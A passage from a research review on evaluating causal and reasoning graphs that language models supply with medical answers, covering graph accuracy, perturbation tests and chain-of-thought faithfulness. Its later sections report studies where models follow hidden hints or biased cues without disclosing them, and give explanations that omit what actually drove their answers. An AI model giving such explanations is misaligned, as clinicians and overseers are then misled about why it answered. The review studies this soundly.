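Three medical students rated each of the 60 graphs from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "mostly accurate". The researchers also compared the graphs with BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph, and the two methods ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Model | Students' accuracy rating | Precision against BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.28 | 0.201 |
| PalmyraMed 70B | 3.13 | 0.243 |

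The matching procedure probably explains much of this. For each node, software found the five BIOS concepts closest in meaning, and GPT-4 decided which of them, if any, matched it. If a node had no match, all its arrows counted as wrong. Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that PalmyraMed learned from sources similar to those behind BIOS and so used more of the same terms.

The procedure was strict about vocabulary but very lenient about causation. An arrow counted as correct if BIOS had a path between its two concepts, in either direction, with at most five other concepts in between. "Stroke causes high blood pressure" would therefore pass whenever "high blood pressure causes stroke" did. Recall was no more informative. It averaged between 0.011 and 0.033 because the reference included every BIOS relation involving any concept in the graph, far more than a small graph could hold.

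The students' ranking is more believable. They noticed that PalmyraMed often listed risk factors as causes and gave some nodes its own name. But the ratings differ only slightly, and rating a whole graph does not show which arrow is wrong.

### Comparing models' graphs with experts' graphs

In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoided the vocabulary problem by giving the models two fixed lists of variables. One list had 13 variables on complications of pregnancy, and the other had eight on brain injury in children on a heart-lung machine. Specialists drew a reference graph for each. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama, OpenBioLLM (a medical model) and versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. They first asked the models about each pair of variables separately, then asked for the whole graph.

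Asking for the whole graph usually worked better than asking about one pair at a time. In the pregnancy study, it reduced Llama's spurious arrows (those absent from the experts' graph) from 41 to 11. Pair-by-pair questions also led some models to give contradictory answers, with arrows in both directions between the same pair. OpenBioLLM gave 99 arrows for pregnancy, and the researchers had to delete 39 of them to remove loops. But even the graphs produced as a whole had 4 to 13 spurious arrows for the children and 5 to 22 for pregnancy.

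Mathur and colleagues also measured how much the errors matter. Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows a reviewer would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other, so it weights all mistakes equally. Structural intervention distance counts the cause-and-effect pairs for which an analyst using the graph would draw a wrong conclusion about an intervention.

In the paracetamol example, if the graph lacks the arrow from the virus to paracetamol, the analyst has no reason to average over the virus and may conclude that the drug causes wheezing. If the graph instead has a spurious arrow from paracetamol to wheezing, the analyst still averages over the virus and finds no effect. In the study of children, DeepSeek and GPT-4o each drew six spurious arrows, but DeepSeek's graph had an intervention distance of 0 and GPT-4o's had a distance of 15.

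An extra arrow is more harmful in a graph that explains an answer to a clinician than in one that a statistician will use. The clinician usually has no dataset to correct the arrow with and may simply believe it, so precision matters more in the explanatory graph.

A newer model did much better at finding the experts' arrows. *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.2, from late 2025, on the same pregnancy data. Its graph from a single prompt had a recall of 1.0 after rounding and a precision of 0.5. The researchers then had the model propose many graphs, scored each by how well it fitted the patient data, and put the best ones into the next prompt. The resulting graph had all 31 of the experts' arrows and 30 more.

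The graph's precision is 31/61, or 0.51, by the usual formula. A clinician reviewed the 30 arrows missing from the reference and rated 26 as established and four as plausible. Counting those 26 as correct raises precision to 57/61, or 0.93, so the low score was mostly due to omissions in the reference.

The higher figure is probably an overestimate, however, because it rests on one clinician from the project, who was judging arrows the system had already proposed. Some of the extra arrows are also doubtful as direct causal links. The graph has an arrow from the mother's age to preterm birth, but Komarasamy and colleagues say that gestational diabetes and preeclampsia, both already in the graph, partly explain this effect. The clinician may have been confirming only that age matters, not that it acts directly.

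Experts also disagree with each other. In *InsightFlow* (2026), a study of causal graphs drawn from mental health sessions, a model's graphs resembled those of two human annotators about as closely as the annotators' graphs resembled each other. One alternative is to compare a graph's predictions with experiments, as *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* does for signalling networks in cells, but this is much harder for a graph about patients.

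### Too many arrows

Incomplete references don't explain all the extra arrows. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models about every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. The models accepted 28.2% of arrows between variables with no direct link or causal path in that direction, 36.0% of arrows that ran the wrong way, and 40.0% of direct arrows where the reference had only an indirect path. The last mistake is like drawing an arrow straight from lisinopril to cardiovascular events when the whole effect runs through blood pressure. The models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for more than 80% of the wrong arrows in each of the last two groups.

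Error rates like these are especially damaging in large graphs, where most possible arrows are false. Suppose a graph has 20 variables, which allows 380 possible arrows, and 30 of those are real. A model that finds 60% of the real arrows and accepts 28% of the others will draw 18 correct arrows and 98 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of its arrows that are correct, is about 0.16. The larger models in the study averaged a precision of 0.41 on a COVID graph, 0.09 on one for liver disease and 0.02 on one for nerve and muscle disorders, which has 186 variables. Their best result, 0.61, was on a seven-variable graph that may have been in some of the models' training data.

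*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found a similar weakness. A language model was right 93.3% of the time about which way an arrow should point, but only 66.4% of the time about whether there should be one. On Alarm, a network for monitoring patients, it was right about whether there should be an arrow only 52.2% of the time. In one Alarm example, the reference has no link from a kinked breathing tube to a shunt, in which blood passes through the lungs without picking up enough oxygen, although it is reasonable to think that the first could lead to the second. In *CausalNHANES*, Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) likewise found that models failed on epidemiology questions where the right answer was no causal relationship.

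Repeating the question can remove some bad arrows. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the judgements that a model gave for at least four of five prompts, the larger models' graphs became 44.7% sparser and precision rose from 0.250 to 0.331. Even then, about two-thirds of the remaining arrows were not in the reference.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

A model can also be consistently wrong. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, using yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs. Each question is similar to a test of one arrow or path in a causal graph. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, wrote 60 scenarios with answers, 20 for each of Pearl's three layers. Seven models, including these two, then answered each question five times.

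The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The large models agreed well with themselves, at 0.62 to 0.96, but agreement between models from different families was at most 0.52. In one setup, Llama 3.3 scored 0.96 for agreement with itself but 0.15 for agreement with the original answers, even though it had written half of them.

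Those original answers were not a reliable reference either. Six experts in medicine and pharmacy gave the scenarios, answers and explanations an average of 3.42 out of 5. One question was whether starting atorvastatin, a statin, would increase the risk of muscle damage in a patient who had a history of muscle disease and was taking the HIV drug bictegravir. The original answer was no, because the two drugs do not interact. But atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself, and when the models later received the question without the long instructions about drug interactions, 47 of 50 responses were yes. In graph form, the original answer left out the arrow from atorvastatin to muscle damage because the prompt had directed attention to drug interactions.

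The citations were no better a sign of reliability. Llama 3.3 always cited a working link to a web page of HIV treatment guidelines, but it had no internet access, so it could not have opened the page.

Agreement among the experts was moderate and fell as the questions became more causal. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.54 for associations, 0.46 for interventions and 0.33 for counterfactuals. Expert opinion is therefore less reliable for checking a counterfactual claim, such as that a patient would have avoided a complication on a different drug, than for checking a claim that a drug and a complication are associated.

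## Testing whether the answer depends on the supplied graph

A medically correct graph may still have had no effect on the answer it accompanies. Researchers can check by changing the graph, asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) tested this on systems that paired a small language model with a knowledge graph of everyday facts. Raman, Chan and colleagues trained each system on the original graph and then altered every link, for example by swapping relations between links, pointing links at the wrong objects, or deleting all but ten of them. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the MHGRN system scored 62.0% with no graph, 68.0% with the original graph, and between 67.0% and 67.7% with the altered graphs.

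On a second set of questions, CommonsenseQA, the graph did matter. It had raised MHGRN's score from 53.4% to 57.2%, and the simple alterations removed the gain. Only one method preserved part of it, with a score of 55.5%. That method used an algorithm to search for relations that made little sense but kept accuracy high. Its success shows that a nonsensical graph can still help a model, but most nonsensical graphs might not.

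When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's entire contribution with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4% on OpenBookQA. Most of its lead over the no-graph model therefore did not depend on facts in the graph, and may have come from differences in how the two models were built and trained.

These systems convert the graph into numbers, whereas most medical systems supply it as text. Newer systems that use the numerical approach give mixed results. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) reports that giving one of them, G-Retriever, a different graph changed its accuracy by about half a point over 1,628 questions. In another of the paper's experiments, the same swap lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Developers therefore can't assume that a result for one system applies to another.

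### How to run the test

Suppose a system recommends lisinopril and shows the chain from the drug through ACE and blood pressure to cardiovascular events. A test of that chain could go like this:

1. Ask the question several times without the graph, to see what the model already knows and how much its answers vary.
2. Ask it again with the graph.
3. Change one part of the graph and leave the instructions, the patient's details and the answer format alone.
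4. Ask again, and check whether the answer changes more often than it does between identical runs.

Deleting the link from ACE to the renin-angiotensin system tests whether the model's answer depends on that link. Replacing the link with an unrelated fact tests the same thing but keeps the prompt about the same length. Corrupting a link, for example by stating that lisinopril raises blood pressure, tests whether the model will follow the graph even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

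| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| A no-graph prompt with the same instructions | Crediting the graph with the effect of an instruction |
| Replacement text of equal length | Confusing the loss of a fact with a shorter prompt |
| Questions the model cannot answer unaided | Missing an effect because the model already knew the answer |
| Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt | Treating random variation as an effect |
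| One answer format, marked in one way | Treating a difference in layout as a difference in accuracy |

*MissDiag* (2026) warns that a lower score after a deletion can mix together the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it and the way the evaluation scores that response. A model that declines to answer because evidence is missing has clearly responded to the graph, perhaps sensibly, but the scorer may mark it wrong, as happened in the cardiovascular pilot.

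### Right graph, wrong graph, no graph

The most detailed test of this kind uses general knowledge instead of medicine. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question came with a graph of 50 triples. Some formed the answer path, the triples that a correct database query would follow to reach the answer. The rest were true facts about nearby entities.

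A strict prompt instructed the models to use only the supplied facts, while a permissive one let them add their own knowledge. The F1 scores below, unlike the earlier ones, measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Right graph | Another question's graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Permissive | 0.627 | 0.231 | not tested |
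| "Answer to the best of your knowledge" | not tested | not tested | 0.299 |

The paper's abstract and introduction compare the strict score of 0.035 with 0.299, and the introduction attributes the 0.299 to the permissive prompt. According to later sections, the 0.299 came from the third prompt in the table.

Under the permissive prompt, swapping the right graph for a wrong one lowered the score by 0.396. The models clearly benefited from the right graph. But the swap removed useful facts and added irrelevant ones at the same time, so this comparison can't show how much each change lowered the score.

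The remaining 0.231 came almost entirely from knowledge stored in the models' parameters. With the wrong graph, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they could not. Someone shown one of those correct answers with its graph would see an explanation unrelated to the answer.

It is less clear whether a wrong graph is worse than none. The overall score was lower with a wrong graph (0.231) than without a graph (0.299), but the prompt also changed, which could account for the whole difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong graph, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027. Canedo would need to run the permissive prompt without a graph to settle this.

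### Facts on and off the answer path

In a separate experiment with the strict prompt and four of the six models, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced other triples with facts from an unrelated question. Replacing every off-path triple made about half the graph irrelevant but changed F1 by only 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). On the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided, the change was 0.015, so parametric knowledge probably does not explain why the overall change was small.

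This suggests that a clinician shown a whole retrieved graph may spend much of her time on facts that made no difference. But the result is an average, and a triple that helped with one question could have hurt with another. The replacements were also irrelevant rather than misleading. Medicine may differ too, because an important fact, such as a warning against a drug in pregnancy, can lie outside the main path.

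The experiment also does not identify which links on the path the models used, because Canedo removed the path only by swapping the entire graph. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), which describes a different retrieval system, reports that accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the paths that supported the answers.

Canedo found the answer paths with queries that already led to the correct answers. A hospital system has no such query for a new question, so it cannot use this method to show readers only the answer path, although that would be tidier. Even when such a query exists, the path it returns through the database may differ from the one the model used.

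Canedo also asked the models to cite the triples they used and measured "evidence faithfulness", the share of cited triples that matched the supplied graph. This fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as irrelevant facts replaced the off-path ones. A high score shows that most of the cited triples were in the prompt, but not that the answer depended on them.

### A comparison that Canedo retracted

Canedo first reported that graphs made models worse at questions requiring several steps. In the original comparison, the prompt included the restriction "use only the provided facts" when models had the correct graph, but not when they had no graph. F1 was 0.082 lower with the graph on three-step questions and 0.338 lower on four-step questions.

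A researcher who removes the graph may also delete the instruction to use the supplied facts, since it seems pointless when there are none. This is a mistake because only the model without a graph can then answer from memory. When Canedo used the strict prompt for both, the graph raised F1 by 0.268 at three steps and 0.147 at four. The four-step gain was inconclusive because it came from only 12 questions.

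Many of the graphs for harder questions were also poor. When asked where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the software retrieved facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button. A model that follows the strict prompt cannot recover from a retrieval error like this, even if it could have answered correctly without the graph.

In the matched comparison, a model told to use only the supplied facts is bound to do badly when it is given none, so the gain from adding a graph will look large. That gain measures how much the graph helps a model that is barred from using its memory, but a clinician usually wants to know how much the graph adds when the model can use its memory. Measuring this requires testing the model with and without the graph, using a prompt that allows it to draw on memory in both cases.

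Canedo could not determine whether the strict instruction lowered or raised F1 when the graph was right. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allowed free prose that the scoring program sometimes failed to read. Depending on how the program handled those failures, the strict instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 or raise it by 0.039, and both results were statistically significant. The permissive prompt's apparent advantage with the right graph, 0.627 against 0.579, is therefore not reliable.

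### When the model already knows the medicine

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested how knowledge learned in training affects models' answers to clinical questions. They develop the graph database used in the study, so they had an interest in finding that graphs help. They connected the database to PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes, and gave four models questions styled on the US medical licensing exam. A separate model searched the graph for relevant facts, and 82% of its searches returned something.

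The graph made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% alone and 92.0% with the searched facts. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, rose from 71.3% to 72.7%. Each test had only 150 to 200 questions, so a benefit of a few points could have gone undetected.

The researchers then invented drugs and diseases that could not have appeared in any model's training data. All four models scored 21% to 23% on four-option questions without the graph, about as well as guessing, and 99% to 100% with it. In a third experiment, the researchers put 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones into the same graph. The models already answered every textbook question correctly without the graph, so it could not improve those scores, but it raised accuracy on the invented facts to 100%, from a range of 22.5% to 32.5%.

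The invented questions were very easy once the model had the graph. A program with no language model also answered all of them by looking up the relevant link. The results show that a model can read a fact it didn't already know and repeat it, which is much simpler than weighing several facts about a patient.

Models can sometimes answer questions about information newer than their training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without a graph, the models still matched the drug to its use about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names carry clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a class of antibiotics. They reliably failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, with one correct answer in 12 attempts. Researchers should therefore test what a model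 can answer without the graph rather than rely on publication dates.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model neither knows the deciding fact nor can infer it. For accuracy, this is close to true by definition. They also claim that facts in public graphs are redundant, which is too broad because a model may be unable to recall an obscure fact even if it is public. In the lifestyle study by Kang and colleagues, paths drawn from published abstracts nearly doubled GPT-5.2's accuracy. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) also reports that models without a graph did far worse than its own graph-based method on questions about Freebase, a public database.

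Results also vary within medicine. In *GraphMed-LT* (2025), a system for medical conversations, removing the retrieved triples lowered accuracy only from 73.0% to 72.3%. The triples may have been mostly redundant, or the system may have made little use of them.

Unchanged accuracy cannot distinguish those two possibilities. A model may use the graph's statement that lisinopril lowers blood pressure, even though it would have given the same answer from memory. Researchers can test for this dependence by corrupting the fact. If the model then changes its answer, the graph at least influenced the new answer. But this doesn't prove that the graph produced the original one, because a false statement may influence the model when a familiar true one would not.

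### Turning deletions into explanations

Some systems run these tests automatically and show the user which parts of the graph had the largest effect. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of about 53,000 nodes built from StatPearls, a medical reference collection. For each question, it finds the shortest path between the medical terms and turns that path into a paragraph that guides the search for documents. It then deletes each node, arrow and triple on the path, one at a time, and checks whether the model picks a different answer.

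In one example, a baby had underdeveloped lungs because it had no kidneys and therefore too little amniotic fluid. The model had to classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path ran from underdeveloped lungs through persistent pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lungs' blood vessels) to low amniotic fluid. The model chose "an association", but its answer changed to "a sequence" when KGRAG-Ex deleted pulmonary hypertension.

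KGRAG-Ex then shows the user a message that pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question. But the correct answer is "a sequence", because one defect led to the next, and pulmonary hypertension had steered the model towards a wrong answer. A clinician could easily read the message as a reason to trust the answer, although the deletion test gave a reason to doubt it. The message would be more useful if it included the model's answer without the node.

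Deleting more of the graph doesn't always have a larger effect, either. Deleting just the relation between pulmonary hypertension and low amniotic fluid changed the answer, but deleting the whole triple did not. Random variation could be responsible, and Balanos and colleagues do not report repeating the same prompt to measure it. The altered path also guides the document search, so a deletion may change other text in the prompt.

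Across 128 examples from a medical entrance exam, deleting a triple had the greatest impact in 57, a node in 41 and an arrow in 30. The method averaged 19 model calls per question, compared with 61 for an older method that deletes small pieces of text, but it is still much slower than answering once.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, extend the idea to answers written in prose. XGRAG compares the original answer a<sub>0</sub> with the answer a<sub>p</sub> after deleting a node or arrow p:

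importance(p) = 1 − similarity(a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>p</sub>)

Software measures how similar the two answers are in meaning, and XGRAG subtracts that similarity from 1 to get a raw score. It then divides every raw score by the highest one. If two deletions give similarities of 0.6 and 0.9, their raw scores are 0.4 and 0.1, and their final scores are 1 and 0.25. Similarities of 0.98 and 0.995 give the same final scores, although neither deletion changed the answer much. The final scores therefore rank the parts of the graph but don't show whether the graph mattered at all, so a clinician would need to see the raw scores too.

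Similarity in meaning is also a risky measure for medical answers. The software might rate "start lisinopril" and "do not start lisinopril" as similar because they share a topic and most of their words, yet score a harmless rewording as a larger change.

XGRAG's evaluation does not establish that its rankings are faithful. Li and colleagues had no independent record of which facts the model used, so they treated the nodes and arrows most similar to the answer as the correct explanation. XGRAG scored an F1 of 0.62 for nodes, compared with 0.54 for deleting words from text. But a fact can resemble an answer without affecting it, and a deletion that exposed an unexpected influence would count as an error. The tests also used stories and trivia, and much of the detailed analysis covered "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", so they provide little evidence about clinical use.

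### How redundancy hides dependence

Deleting one fact at a time fails to show a fact's importance when another fact is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the graph contains the full lisinopril chain and also a separate triple stating that lisinopril treats high blood pressure, and the model recommends the drug given either one. Deleting only the chain or only the triple leaves the answer unchanged, so both get an importance of zero, even if deleting both would change the answer.

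*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents, where removing one agent has no effect if an identical agent can cover for it. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In the lisinopril example, whichever fact comes first makes the answer possible and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of ½. But the amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of parts, since twenty triples have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible combinations.

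Researchers can also delete all the copies together. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Fact, Many Places*, using long documents in which a figure in a chart may reappear in the text or summary. They first covered the passage that a benchmark listed as the evidence, then every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered but failed once the copies were covered too. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but covering random text of the same size changed just 4% to 10% of answers.

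The experiment shows that those answers depended on the fact, but not which copy of it the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that covering more copies wouldn't show this either. A system may therefore correctly report to a clinician that an answer needed the link between lisinopril and blood pressure, but have no basis for saying that the model took that link from the displayed chain rather than from a retrieved abstract.

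Matching names does not find every copy in a graph. XGRAG merges nodes such as "Watch" and "Gold Watch", which raised its F1 on the Goldilocks story from 0.41 to 0.71. Merging would not help when two different paths lead to the same conclusion, such as one through a drug's mechanism and another through a trial result. A tester would have to look for such paths and delete them together.

Parametric knowledge, which the model acquired in training, is another copy of the information in the graph, and editing the prompt cannot remove it. Replacing lisinopril and ACE with invented names throughout the question and graph would largely avoid this problem, because the model would have learned nothing about those names. But it might then rely on the graph much more than it does for a drug it learned about in training.

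## Testing whether a written reasoning graph produced the answer

A model that writes its own reasoning graph can include arrows that suit an answer it has already reached, whereas a retrieved graph exists before the model starts to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this problem to developers scoring a chain of thought by its final answer, which a model can often reach without following the steps it writes. A model that recognises an exam question and then writes plausible reasons for the familiar answer scores as well as one that works the answer out.

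A reasoning graph, like reasoning written in sentences, may not have produced the model's answer, and checking its medical content doesn't show whether it did. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be both correct and complete without having caused the answer, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and observe the result.

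### Hidden hints and missing steps

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts the best-known early demonstration, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted misleading cues in prompts. Models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues give a similar example in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, personality and skills, but never gender.

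Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut the chain of thought short, removed steps, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models varied widely in how much they relied on their chains, and larger models seemed to rely on them less. Size may not have caused that difference. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, and *One Faithful Pass* describes other work in which reliance depended on the model's training and how much computation the problem needed.

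Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering, do better but still leave out much of what influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, and found that disclosure varied with the model's architecture, its training and the type of hint.

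Hint tests can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not whether the model used the steps it wrote. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. The share was higher in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. It reached 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4 on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, possibly because these questions require the model to combine several findings. However, a model can sometimes fill in a missing step by itself, so it may have used a sentence even if removing that sentence doesn't change the answer.

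These results fit the evidence cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that reasoning chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. When the model doesn't need them, it may keep writing long after its answer is fixed.

### Chains of thought on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 MedQA questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. A subtler cue, in which the right answer to every example question was B, had almost no effect.

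Afolabi and colleagues also redacted the models' stated steps one at a time, and only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. They conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but average accuracy fell by one to five points. They based this conclusion on comparing the share of right answers that became wrong with the share of wrong answers that became right, and these shares have different denominators. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only eight wrong ones, so redactions could correct a higher share of its wrong answers and still make more answers wrong than right.

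Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions instead. They changed the patient's age or sex, or a clinical detail such as "reports fever", and checked both the reasoning chain and the answer. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then asked about chronic mountain sickness. The model reasoned about acute mountain sickness again and gave the same answer, acetazolamide. In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, most of them small, the chain left out the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

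That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edits and found that 98.5% left the original answer defensible, so most answers had no need to change. A doctor might also leave out a detail that made no difference. It is more troubling when the answer changes and the chain never mentions the new detail. Chains mentioned it only 10.5% of the time, so this happened in about 17% of cases.

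Xu and colleagues also cut, reordered or altered the reasoning chains of 14 models, then let the models continue from the edited versions. The median change in accuracy was about zero, although the models still had the question and could have solved it again from scratch. The paper calls such chains "decorative", meaning that they did not drive the answer. A chain is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what drove the answer.

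*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, a difference that Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. But several findings usually support a correct diagnosis, so removing one often shouldn't change it. Wrong answers may also be less stable. Removals changed the answer more often when a model's answers to the unchanged question varied, so some of those changes may have been random.

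In the worked example, the model cites five concepts for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the paper counts three of them as causes of the answer. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions about the baby and do not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

### Comparing what mattered with what the model cited

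Matton and colleagues measure how far a change shifts the model's answers over many attempts, which makes random variation less of a problem. Their medical test used 30 MedQA questions about patients and worked like this:

1. GPT-4o listed the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. It rewrote the question to remove one concept and leave the rest alone.
3. The model under test answered each version 50 times, with an explanation each time.
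4. GPT-4o recorded which concepts each explanation presented as an influence on the answer.

They removed concepts instead of changing them because it is hard to know what a small change in a clinical value should do. Each concept gets two scores. The causal effect (CE) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

CE = D<sub>KL</sub>( P(answer | changed question) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

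CE is zero if removing a concept makes no difference. In an invented example, a model splits its answers 90% to 10% between two treatments. If removing a concept shifts the split to 77% and 23%, the CE is about 0.07, while a shift to 60% and 40% gives a CE of about 0.31.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question, so it is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that mattered. A statistical model pools information across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

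In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. At the hospital she is alert and oriented but anorexic, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and food. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment from cognitive behavioural therapy, inpatient psychiatric care, antidepressants and appetite stimulants.

| Concept | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect (CE) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited (EE) | GPT-4o: effect (CE) | GPT-4o: cited (EE) |
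|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Mental status had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's choice, but Claude never cited it and always cited the vital signs, which had much less effect. A graph based on Claude's explanations would have an arrow from vital signs to treatment and no node for mental status. A clinician couldn't use that graph to check whether Claude had misjudged the patient's mental status.

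The low score for vital signs may be partly due to redundancy. The collapse and the emergency fluids also suggest that the patient was physically unwell, so removing the vital signs alone might change little. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. But redundancy can't explain why Claude left out the most influential concept.

Over the 30 questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the models, as Claude's 90% credible interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59. The scores are also a poor guide to current models, because the GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, the Claude version from June 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older. Researchers could rerun the method on any current model, since it requires only the model's answers and explanations.

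The same method could test a written graph if the last step recorded which concepts appear as nodes. It would not test the arrows between them. A graph could include all the influential findings and still connect them in ways unrelated to the answer.

### Editing the structure the model wrote

Researchers can test the connections by editing what the model wrote and seeing whether the answer follows. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns a written structure, M, into an answer. One task was to mark chemistry homework by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. Any edited structure, M\*, then has exactly one correct result, C(M\*). They use three measures:

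- F<sub>ID</sub> is the share of cases in which the model's stated answer matches C(M), the result of its own structure.
- F<sub>OOD</sub> is the share in which its new answer matches C(M\*) after an edit.
- F<sub>strong</sub> is the share in which both answers match.

Suppose a checklist has items worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the model ticks the first two and gives a mark of 5, which is consistent with the checklist. A researcher then unticks the second item and asks for the mark again. The model has followed the edit if it now gives 3 and ignored the edit if it still gives 5.

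Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models on four tasks. On three of the tasks, F<sub>strong</sub> was on average 18 to 23 percentage points below F<sub>ID</sub>. The drop was largest for the biggest model, Qwen3-235B, on a task that involved tracing a short program. Its answers matched its own trace 74% of the time but passed both checks only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the result directly from the program, so it didn't need the trace.

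Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, so a doctor who fixes a mistake in a model's diagnostic checklist may not get a better diagnosis. But the two types of edit involved different questions. Corrections were possible only where the model had made a mistake, and those questions may have been harder.

Instructing the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth had mixed results. Giving the structure to a program that applied the rule worked much better and removed most of the gap between F<sub>ID</sub> and F<sub>strong</sub>.

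### Computing the answer from the graph

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write graphs that a program can execute. Each node holds either a number or an operation, and the arrows show which nodes feed into which. The program works through the graph in order, and the value of the last node is the answer. A medical version could calculate a dose from a patient's weight, with one node holding 70 kg, another holding 5 mg per kg, and a third multiplying them to give 350 mg.

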